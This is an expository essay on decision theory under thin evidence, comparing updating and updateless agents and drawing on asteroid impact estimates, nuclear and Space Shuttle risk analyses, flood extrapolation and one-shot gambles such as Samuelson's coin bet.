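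People disagree about whether it is rational to pay Omega. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, notes that the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend refusing, although agreeing before the toss would have been worthwhile under either theory. A defender of updating can reply that the agent now knows how the coin landed and should use its current probabilities. Meacham answers that this assumes the rule in dispute if "should" already means maximizing expected utility by current probabilities.

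A symmetric version makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then hands over $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both results ends up $9,900 richer, and an agent that refuses on both gets nothing. But this doesn't settle the original case, where someone who pays after tails is $100 poorer. Dai has become less confident about the theory and wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track".

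### A bound on thin evidence

The dam problem has no such links between possible histories, so the updating and updateless companies act alike however much evidence they get. When they get little evidence, both may act as if they had none.

If all the evidence the company could get before choosing has a combined likelihood ratio between 1/c and c, the posterior odds must stay within a factor of c of the prior odds. For the inspector's report, c is 1.5. The prior odds of a burst are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds lie between 1 to 13.5 and 1 to 6, a probability between about 7% and 14%.

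The effect on the decision depends on the cost of moving the stock, because that cost sets the probability above which moving is worthwhile. The last column of the table describes a company that commits beforehand to whichever single act its prior favours.

| Cost of moving | Threshold | After a reassuring report (6.9%) | After an alarming report (14.3%) | Fixed act chosen by the prior (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
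| $5 million | 5% | Move | Move | Move |
| $12 million | 12% | Stay | Move | Stay |
| $20 million | 20% | Stay | Stay | Stay |

With a threshold of 5% or 20%, the choice is prior-bound. The updating, updateless and committed companies all do the same thing, whatever the inspector reports. With a threshold of 12%, an alarming report changes what the updating and updateless companies do but not what the committed company does. Ignoring the report costs the committed company an average of about $1 million.

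In ordinary problems, therefore, updating and updateless agents choose the same acts however much evidence they receive. An updating agent with thin evidence is as bound to its prior as an updateless one, but the same is true when evidence is plentiful. Thin evidence matters because it can leave both agents acting as if they had ignored the evidence, which happens only if the threshold lies outside the range the posterior can reach.

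The factor c has to cover all the evidence combined. Five independent reports like the inspector's could together have a likelihood ratio as high as 7.6, which would raise the probability of a burst to 46%. If the five inspectors all relied on the same faulty survey, the combined ratio would be much closer to 1.5.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to the company's belief about the dam, but the company may still learn other things that change its decision. If a haulage firm cuts its price for moving the stock from $20 million to $5 million, moving becomes worthwhile even without new evidence about the dam. A choice is fully prior-bound only if no available evidence about costs, benefits or alternatives could reverse it either.

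An agent can also be wrong about what evidence will turn up. Suppose moving the stock costs $20 million, and the company, expecting no better evidence than the inspector's report, signs a contract to leave it where it is. A week later, engineers find water coming through the dam wall. If that finding is 1,000 times as probable when the dam is about to burst as when it isn't, the probability of a burst is now 99%. An updating company would move the stock, and so would an updateless company whose policy covered such findings, but this company can't because it has committed itself to a fixed act. In a problem without links between histories, an agent loses nothing by letting its policy respond to unexpected evidence, so even an agent that feels sure a choice is prior-bound has little reason to commit to an act early.

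Linked payoffs can lead the updating and updateless companies to act differently even when evidence about the dam is thin. Suppose moving the stock costs $12 million, as before, and an insurer knows the company well. The insurer will refund $10 million if the company moves its stock after an alarming report, but only if the insurer is confident that the company would also have moved it after a reassuring one. Always moving has an expected cost of $7.8 million, compared with $9 million for moving only after an alarming report, so the updateless company moves its stock even after a reassuring report. The updating company leaves its stock in place after a reassuring report, because it can no longer get the refund and the probability of a burst is only 6.9%.

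These companies would disagree even if the report were pure noise. An alarming report would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the dam, but the company could still rule out having received a reassuring one. A bound on what the agents can learn about a catastrophe doesn't limit what they can learn about which history they are in, and they disagree because of that knowledge when payoffs are linked.

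### Trapped priors

When payoffs are linked, an updateless agent can keep acting on its prior however much evidence it gets. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. An agent that expects to meet one of the two should adopt a policy of paying Omega only if its probability of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Suppose two updateless agents initially put that probability at 30% and 40%, and both then meet Omega after the coin has landed tails. They now agree about everything that has happened, but the first pays and the second refuses, and no further evidence will make them choose alike. Two updating agents with the same priors would both refuse.

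In Abram Demski's version of the problem, Omega comes back every week, always referring to the same coin toss, and would have paid out every week if the coin had landed heads. The case for paying by the prior is the same each time, so the updateless agent keeps paying. After two years it has given up $10,400 for the sake of a world it knows isn't real. Demski thinks many people who would pay once will begin to doubt the policy. One suggestion is to treat the heads and tails histories as two parties who bargain. If the agent starts with $500, Omega will visit five times, and the parties agree to maximize the product of their final wealth, then the agent pays twice and stops.

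Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents risk having trapped priors. Such an agent may have correct beliefs about its situation, but it acts on a policy that it chose when it knew much less. The term doesn't mean here that the agent's beliefs resist evidence, or that it has entered a trap in the sense of irreversible damage.

The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Alice and another driver are driving towards each other, and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. The other driver moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own. An ordinary driver can predict her policy and chooses his best response to it. A reckless driver always dares. Suppose Alice gains 1 if only the other driver swerves, loses 1 if only she does, and loses 10 in a crash.

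| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary driver | Against a reckless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | +1 | −10 |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is the better policy if Alice's prior probability that the other driver is reckless is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she puts it at 5%, the updateless Alice dares, with an expected gain of 0.45. Ordinary drivers swerve in response to this policy, so if she sees the other driver dare, she can be certain that he is reckless, but she still drives into him. If half of all drivers are actually reckless, her policy loses an average of 4.5, and she doesn't change it because of anything she learns on the road. The updating Alice never crashes, but every driver who can predict her dares, and she swerves.

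If Alice met many drivers, and each one responded only to what she would do given her record of past encounters, her policy could be to start swerving once that record showed that reckless drivers were common. The trapped prior is most harmful in a one-shot game, where she has no such record.

Soto is especially concerned about encounters between such agents, including future AI systems. Each has a reason to commit to daring as early as possible, before it learns something that would make it back down. Even thinking about the other agent might reveal such information, so each may commit after very little thought, and if all of them do so, they crash. Soto sees a basic trade-off in letting an act depend on more information, which helps an agent respond well to its situation but may also let others manipulate it. No rule for choosing which information to use works for every prior.

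Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a closely related decision theory, replied that updateless agents do learn, in the sense that they react to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted. He argued that they should never need to avoid information unless another agent specifically punishes them for knowing it. Soto agreed with this description but thought the problem remained, because the agent still decides in advance which information will affect its actions, and it may decide badly.

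The dam and urn cases show that Yudkowsky is right about what an updateless agent can do. But the reply doesn't help Alice, who sees the reckless driver and does what her past self wanted, because her mistake was the 5% prior. The updateless policy is the best one according to the prior, which is a good reason to adopt it only if the agent has grounds to trust that prior. An agent facing an unprecedented situation often has few.

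### Open-minded updatelessness

Alice might never have thought of reckless drivers, which would be a worse mistake than underestimating them. Demski and Garrabrant observe that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Any real agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so it will sometimes have to think of new possibilities after it has chosen its policy.

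*Open-minded updatelessness* compares two ways of handling a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores it and sticks to its plan. This can lead to disaster, and the plan may no longer make sense, for example if the agent discovers that a planned act is impossible. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy still open to it under that revised prior.

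Suppose Alice has never considered reckless drivers and plans to dare. When the other driver dares, the possibility occurs to her. If she decides she should have given it a probability of 30% from the start, always daring has an expected value of −2.3, so she switches to swerving. If she decides on 5%, she still dares. In both cases she revises her prior, changing which possibilities it includes and how much weight each one should have had from the start, but she doesn't update on the fact that this particular driver has just dared.

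An ordinary driver who foresees all this can exploit Alice. He dares because he knows that this will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved. *Open-minded updatelessness* proves that no version of the idea can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. The paper describes a second version, which ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would leave the agent exploitable, but favors the version that is optimal by the revised prior. If Alice had known about reckless drivers from the start and given them a 30% probability, she would have swerved, and ordinary drivers would have exploited her too.

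One critic, who had earlier described the race to make commitments, replied that the race would start again, with agents competing to do outrageous things to put new possibilities into each other's priors. The defence of the proposal is that other agents can gain only by making Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know. This seems right as long as Alice gives the new possibility the weight it deserves. But she has to choose that weight just after someone with an interest in the answer has pointed the possibility out, and a convincing bluff could lead her to choose 30% when 5% would have been reasonable.

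The critic also found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy", because it requires Alice to separate what she has observed from what she could have worked out without observing anything. Meacham has a related difficulty deciding which initial probabilities a cohesive agent should use. Using the first probabilities the agent ever had would be arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the ones the agent ought to have with no evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to have the same initial probabilities.

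Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent who thinks of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If the company thought a flood was three times as likely as an earthquake to burst the dam, it should keep that ratio after it thinks of sabotage. The rule doesn't determine how probable sabotage is, though. It can also fail when the new possibility affects how likely the old ones are. If the company realizes that someone may have misread the old flood records, it should probably change the ratio.

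Another reader suggested that Alice should have set aside some probability from the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* accepts this as good practice, and doing so might have made her more cautious about committing. But she still has to decide what to do when one of those possibilities becomes specific. And because a hypothesis of "something else" gives no definite probability to any observation, Alice can't calculate a likelihood ratio for it.

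### Events nobody had thought of

Chlorofluorocarbons came into use as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A manufacturer in 1930 would not have assigned this idea a probability at all, because nobody had thought of it. The bound on thin evidence doesn't apply here, since there are no prior odds for the evidence to multiply.

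In 1974, an updating manufacturer and an updateless one would both have had to choose a new prior. The updating manufacturer couldn't have reached a probability for ozone loss by applying Bayes' rule to its old beliefs, and the updateless manufacturer's policy would have had no instructions for the news. Open-mindedness is useful here because it requires the agent to judge how plausible the idea was before counting the evidence that brought it to mind. An agent that skips this step may count the same evidence twice, first in the prior and then in the update.

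Each manufacturer would have been free to drop its beliefs of 1930, but would have had to rely for a while on the prior it had just made up. Scientists could then test that prior by measuring the atmosphere, and in 1985 they reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. If a new danger leaves no time for such measurements, the prior people choose when they first think of the danger may determine what they do.

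## Indirect evidence about events that have not happened

Chemists learned a good deal about whether chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer before anyone saw a hole in it. They measured the reactions involved in laboratories and looked for chlorine compounds in the upper atmosphere. An agent may likewise know a lot about an event that has never happened.

Indirect evidence is the best reason to doubt that an agent who has never seen an event must act on something close to its prior. If a factory has run a thousand batches without an explosion, its engineers learn little by counting explosions. But they may understand the chemistry that would cause one, remember batches that nearly exploded, measure how often each part fails, or extrapolate from small fires to large ones. Any of these can change their estimate of the risk by a large factor, though each requires its own assumption.

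### An asteroid on a known course

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile first detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide with a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated chance rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, and soon reached 0.004%. The estimate fell by a factor of nearly 800 before the asteroid could either hit or miss Earth.

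ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a familiar pattern. Astronomers begin with a wide range of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. Better measurements shrink that range. While Earth is still inside it, Earth takes up a growing share of the range, so the estimated chance of impact rises. Once Earth falls outside the range, the chance falls sharply.

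The asteroid's possible collision with the Moon on the same day shows the arithmetic. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reduces the outcome to a single coordinate. After the 2025 observations, the best estimate was −269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km, and a collision required a value between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A normal distribution puts the chance of collision at 4.2%, close to the 4.3% that NASA (2026) reported. The table shows how this chance would have changed if the best estimate had stayed the same while the measurements improved.

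| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 3,000 km | 0.2% |

In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice more. The new best estimate was −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The nearest point that would mean a collision was 28 standard deviations from this estimate.

If astronomers' estimates are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% impact probability will later turn out to be harmless, so the drop in the estimate doesn't show that the earlier figures were mistakes.

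Calculations like these still start from a prior, because a few observations over about an hour show an asteroid's direction but hardly its distance. Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli (2015), in *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts*, tested three priors on 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that struck Sudan about 20 hours after its discovery. The first tends to favour nearby objects, the second is uniform over distance and speed, and the third follows a model of the asteroid population.

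| Observations | Prior favouring nearby objects | Uniform prior | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, over 43 minutes | 67% | 0.37% | 0.35% |
| 7, over 99 minutes | 97% | 98% | 96% |

Three more observations removed a 190-fold disagreement about an event that could happen only once. Washout was possible because astronomers have tested the accuracy of their telescopes and the law of gravity on many other objects. That law hardly varies between asteroids, so in the two-level model τ is close to zero and evidence from other objects counts almost fully. A one-shot event can therefore have a large effective sample size, and a choice that depends on it need not be prior-bound.

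The method assumes that astronomers understand their measurement errors. For another asteroid, 2004 AS1, the same three priors gave chances of impact between 8% and 22% after four observations. The asteroid was much farther away, but large errors in the observations had made it look close. *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard* (2026), which describes a warning system for imminent impacts, still reports that the choice of prior has a significant effect on its results.

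The measurements also have to arrive in time. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that a full moon stopped observations for about a week in February 2025, and that the asteroid faded so much in that time that astronomers then needed much larger telescopes. In 2004, astronomers ruled out an impact by the asteroid Apophis within days of its estimated probability reaching almost 3%, because they found the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery.

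### Near misses and chains of steps

Most dangerous systems are less well understood than an orbit, but engineers can still look for precursors, events that would have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to do this since 1979. Its analysts use a risk model to calculate how likely faults and mishaps at reactors were to end in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million.

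Suppose a group of reactors has run for 10,000 reactor-years without a core melt, but has had 20 precursors, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming one. By the rule of three, the clean record alone is consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 3,300 per reactor-year. The precursors imply 0.02 expected core melts over that period, or 1 in 500,000 per reactor-year. The count of 20 is fairly solid evidence, but the 1-in-1,000 chance comes from the risk model, not from observation.

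A similar method breaks the accident into steps and measures how often each one happens. Suppose an explosion at the factory requires a batch to overheat and a relief valve to fail. Of the 1,000 batches so far, 50 overheated, and the valve opened every time. On a test bench, the same type of valve failed 4 times in 2,000 trials. Multiplying 5% by 0.2% gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 per batch. To establish even an upper bound that low from its explosion record alone, the factory would need to run 30,000 batches without an explosion.

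But perhaps heat makes the valve jam. If the engineers can't rely on the bench tests, they have only the 50 overheated batches, and the rule of three then allows a failure rate of up to 6%. Multiplying this by 5% gives an upper bound of 0.3% per batch, the same as the bound from a thousand batches without an explosion. Splitting the accident into steps therefore improved the bound only because the engineers assumed that the valve works as well in a hot reactor as on the bench.

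The method is still useful because engineers can test that assumption by heating a valve, which is much cheaper and safer than waiting for explosions. However, the method cannot account for steps that nobody has listed.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares one famous calculation of this type with later events. The Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years at American plants. Commercial reactors worldwide had three core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. If the predicted rate had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more would have been only 4%.

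Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that the study had covered. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and at Chernobyl the operators made errors that existing risk analyses did not consider. An error of about fourfold is still small compared with how much people's guesses might have varied without the study. It would matter most to someone whose decision depended on the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000.

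### From moderate floods to extreme ones

Extreme value theory uses milder events to estimate the chance of worse ones. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow a standard family of distributions:

chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a fat tail. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, e^(−y/β), and when ξ is negative, y has an upper limit.

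Suppose a river has risen above 5 metres 20 times in a century, by an average of half a metre, and no flood has come close to the top of the town's 8-metre embankment. All three rows match the observed frequency and average size of the floods.

| Shape (ξ) | Yearly chance of reaching 8 metres |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | zero |
| 0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 490 |

With 20 floods, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about 0.22, so the record can hardly distinguish these rows. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 floods, or 2,000 years. A lower threshold would provide more floods, but smaller floods may follow a different pattern. Kallehauge (2022), in *Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Extreme Value Theory*, notes that choosing a threshold is difficult. Without an assumed distribution, however, estimating a level that only one observation in 10,000 exceeds takes at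 least 10,000 observations.

Kallehauge's remedy is to add prior information from similar cases. In simulations, a precise prior cut the error about tenfold, while a vague one made little difference. But the simulations drew the true values from the same prior that the method used, so they can't show how much harm a wrong prior would do. Extrapolation also assumes that the same process causes moderate and extreme events. If the worst flood would come from an upstream dam failing, a thousand years of records of rain-fed floods would be poor evidence about it.

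### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

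The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last all returned safely, which favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. With only the flight record as evidence, NASA would have needed a disaster to learn which group was closer to the truth.

Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and earlier flights of such rockets provided plenty of other evidence. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature designs might achieve a failure rate of 1 in 50 and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

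NASA officials replied that these were mostly the wrong cases, because designers build crewed rockets to higher standards. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, which NASA replaced with 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 as an "engineering judgment". The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* quotes the chief engineer as saying that similar estimates for the Apollo missions were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

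The NASA managers' figure implied that the shuttle's boosters were thousands of times safer than the record of older rockets suggested. The managers had no comparable evidence for such an improvement, though NASA could reasonably ask whether older rockets belonged in the reference class.

Component tests gave similar evidence. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, would bring at least one more surprise, which implies a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Other estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100, so people disagreed despite knowing the engines' history.

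After 30 years of shuttle flights, NASA went back and estimated the risk of the early ones. The study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a newspaper account relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. By any of these figures, even the engineers had greatly underestimated the risk.

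The flight record up to and including Challenger's loss cannot confirm this. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss was 0.71% if the figures relayed by Pearlman are right, and 0.79% if the risk was a constant 1 in 100 per flight. The higher estimates are based on a detailed model of how the shuttle could fail, which NASA improved using what it learned from both accidents.

The shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. This is fair if he meant that nobody could have established the figure of 1 in 10. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. But that is still 1 in 50, which would have been enough to refute the managers.

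Indirect evidence reduces risk only if someone acts on it. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed the main causes. The risk fell substantially only after the accidents had made those causes obvious.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Indirect methods can produce risks far smaller than any record of events could support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that such a figure is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

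P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk in a safety report is one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |

Ord and colleagues use the middle row as their example. The calculated risk of one in a billion hardly affects any of the answers. A reader who relies on this one report ends up with about a thousandth of the risk they would assign if the report were wrong, and that assigned risk may rest on little besides their prior. Two readers who disagree a hundredfold about the assigned risk will still disagree by about as much after reading the report, even if they trust its argument equally.

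The chance of serious error may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would need retracting if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a particle collider safety argument that put the annual risk of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

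Experts can also leave something out of a model even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

Ord and colleagues also fault the collider's safety case for overlooking the bias from survival, which Tegmark and Bostrom later corrected. Thomas's argument implies that survival needs no such correction. Whoever is right, experts made a mistake in reasoning about a catastrophe, either in the original case or in the correction.

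One objection is that errors can make a calculated risk too high as well as too low. This matters for moderate probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can be only slightly too high, while it can be far too low. Another objection is that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so the argument seems to imply that every action is forbidden. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel.

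The warning about calculation errors matters less for the asteroid estimates. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flawed calculation could add at most 0.1 percentage points to an estimated impact probability of 3.1%. The same chance of error could matter more for the 0.004% estimate, but ESA reached a similarly tiny figure with its own system.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. A safety analysis for a later collider gave three reasons why it would not create a dangerous black hole, each intended to hold even if the previous ones failed. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments can offer much less protection if they share a hidden assumption. If that assumption had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false, and all three depended on it, the probability of all three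 failing would be at least 1 in 10,000.

Past analyses can also suggest how large a correction to make. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz rocket and its close relative, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two risks were about equal for Delta, whose engineers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. An analyst could multiply a new estimate by a similar factor, but would have to decide which of these rockets the new system most resembled.

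### Warnings or proof of resilience

On several shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Managers noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not expected any erosion. A crack a third of the way through a bridge beam would likewise show that the design had failed, even if the bridge was still standing.

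Two people can disagree in this way even if both update correctly. In a simplified version, the risk of disaster is the chance that a ring erodes multiplied by the chance that an eroded ring burns through. A ring that erodes but holds is a reason to raise the first estimate and lower the second. Suppose an engineer and a manager both initially estimate the risk at 0.5%, and six of the next 24 flights have erosion but no burn-through.

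| | Chance of erosion | Chance of burn-through after erosion | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, before | 1%, Beta(1, 99) | 50%, Beta(10, 10) | 0.5% |
| Engineer, after | 5.6% | 38% | 2.2% |
| Manager, before | 25%, Beta(5, 15) | 2%, Beta(1, 49) | 0.5% |
| Manager, after | 25% | 1.8% | 0.45% |

The engineer and the manager began with the same estimate of the risk. The engineer hardly expected erosion, so the near misses more than quadrupled the engineer's estimate. The manager expected erosion all along, so each ring that held slightly lowered the manager's estimate. The two estimates now differ almost fivefold. Incidents involving AI systems can be ambiguous in the same way.

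With enough flights these two would agree, because either some eroded rings would burn through or a great many would hold. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that people who are slightly unsure how signals relate to the question may still disagree after an endless series of them. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a problem with the measurements.

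Suppose erosion is now only a sign of whether the boosters are dangerous. The engineer expects erosion on 30% of flights if the boosters are dangerous and 10% if they are safe. The manager expects 35% and 10%. Both are nearly sure of their figures, with about a 1% chance of being wrong by five percentage points or more. But the distribution of their possible errors has a fat tail, so doubling the size of a large error only cuts its probability to about a quarter.

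If erosion then occurs on exactly 30% of flights forever, the engineer's likelihood ratio in favour of danger approaches 40,000. The manager's ratio is only 16, because the manager has to assume an error of 5 points if the boosters are dangerous or 20 points if they are safe. If both began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety, the engineer ends at 40 to 1 in favour of danger and the manager at about 62 to 1 in favour of safety, even though they agree exactly on how often erosion will happen in future.

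If both became surer of their figures, the engineer's ratio would rise without limit, but the manager's would stay at 16. If their possible errors followed a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the manager would also become practically certain of danger. In their main example, Acemoglu and colleagues find that this difference in tails determines whether slight doubt can cause lasting disagreement. They also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before moving apart.

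A different kind of evidence could help the engineer and the manager where more flights of the same kind would not. Challenger launched in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and engineers had warned about the effect of cold on the O-rings. At a public hearing during the investigation, Feynman put a piece of the ring material in iced water and showed that it lost its springiness when cold.

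## Decision rules when the prior settles the choice

When no measurement or experiment can settle a question before the deadline, the agent still has to choose. It can maximize expected utility under its prior, but many people are uneasy about staking something irreplaceable on one uncertain number. Some think a choice made only once calls for a different rule from one made many times. The dispute over Peters's coin gamble raised this question, and an older story about a coin illustrates it more clearly.

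### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet over lunch. Each could pick a side of a coin, win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. He explained that, by the law of large numbers, he was virtually sure to come out ahead over a hundred tosses.

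Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the hundred bets could lead to, must refuse the hundred as well. This holds even though the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing any money at about 1 in 2,300. The proof works backwards from the last bet. After 99 tosses, the colleague would refuse one more, whatever he had won or lost. The hundredth bet therefore makes the package worse, and he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

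The condition about wealth is more demanding than it looks. An expected utility maximizer refuses the bet only if gaining $200 is worth less than avoiding a loss of $100. If extra money matters less as people get richer, an extra dollar must lose more than half its value each time wealth rises by $300. Someone who became $3,000 richer would then value a dollar less than a thousandth as much as before, which is true of hardly anyone. A person with logarithmic utility would accept the single bet at any wealth above $200. So the colleague either would have accepted the bet at some other level of wealth or wasn't maximizing the expected utility of his wealth. Stefánsson reports that the economist Matthew Rabin took the second view and called the theory's implications here "ludicrous".

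Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. Splitting one bet of $200 against $100 into a hundred bets of $2 against $1 keeps the expected gain at $50 and leaves almost no chance of a loss. An insurer that covers more ships increases the most it could lose, and reduces each owner's risk only if more owners share the total. A person who faces a one-shot choice can sometimes reduce their risk by staking less or sharing the stake, without changing decision rules. This doesn't help if the stake can't be divided, like a life.

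### Expected utility without a long run

If expected utility were only a good policy on average over many choices, a single choice would be outside its scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), arguments from the long run have fallen somewhat out of favour. Many defenders rely instead on axioms about consistent preferences. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version there are four:

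- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: the agent's preference between two gambles stays the same if both are mixed, in equal proportion, with a third.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. None of the axioms depends on repetition, so they apply to a single play as much as to a thousand. A critic who wants a special rule for one-shot choices has to reject at least one of them.

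Critics of expected utility theory usually target its independence axiom, because of an example by Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, option A pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Most people choose A. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, most people switch to B, although the change affects both options equally. Expected utility theory can't account for both choices, whatever values a person places on the three prizes, yet many people stand by their choices after hearing why they conflict with the theory.

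### Buchak's alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule that allows such preferences. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is utility, p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function for the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) equals p², an even chance of improvement is weighted by a quarter, so a coin toss between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth 25. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts from the utility of the worst and adds each successive improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

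This rule can make sense of Samuelson's colleague. Suppose he values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p².

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Value by Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | about $9 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |

He refuses one bet and accepts a hundred. He also refuses two, which is what the real colleague told Samuelson he would do.

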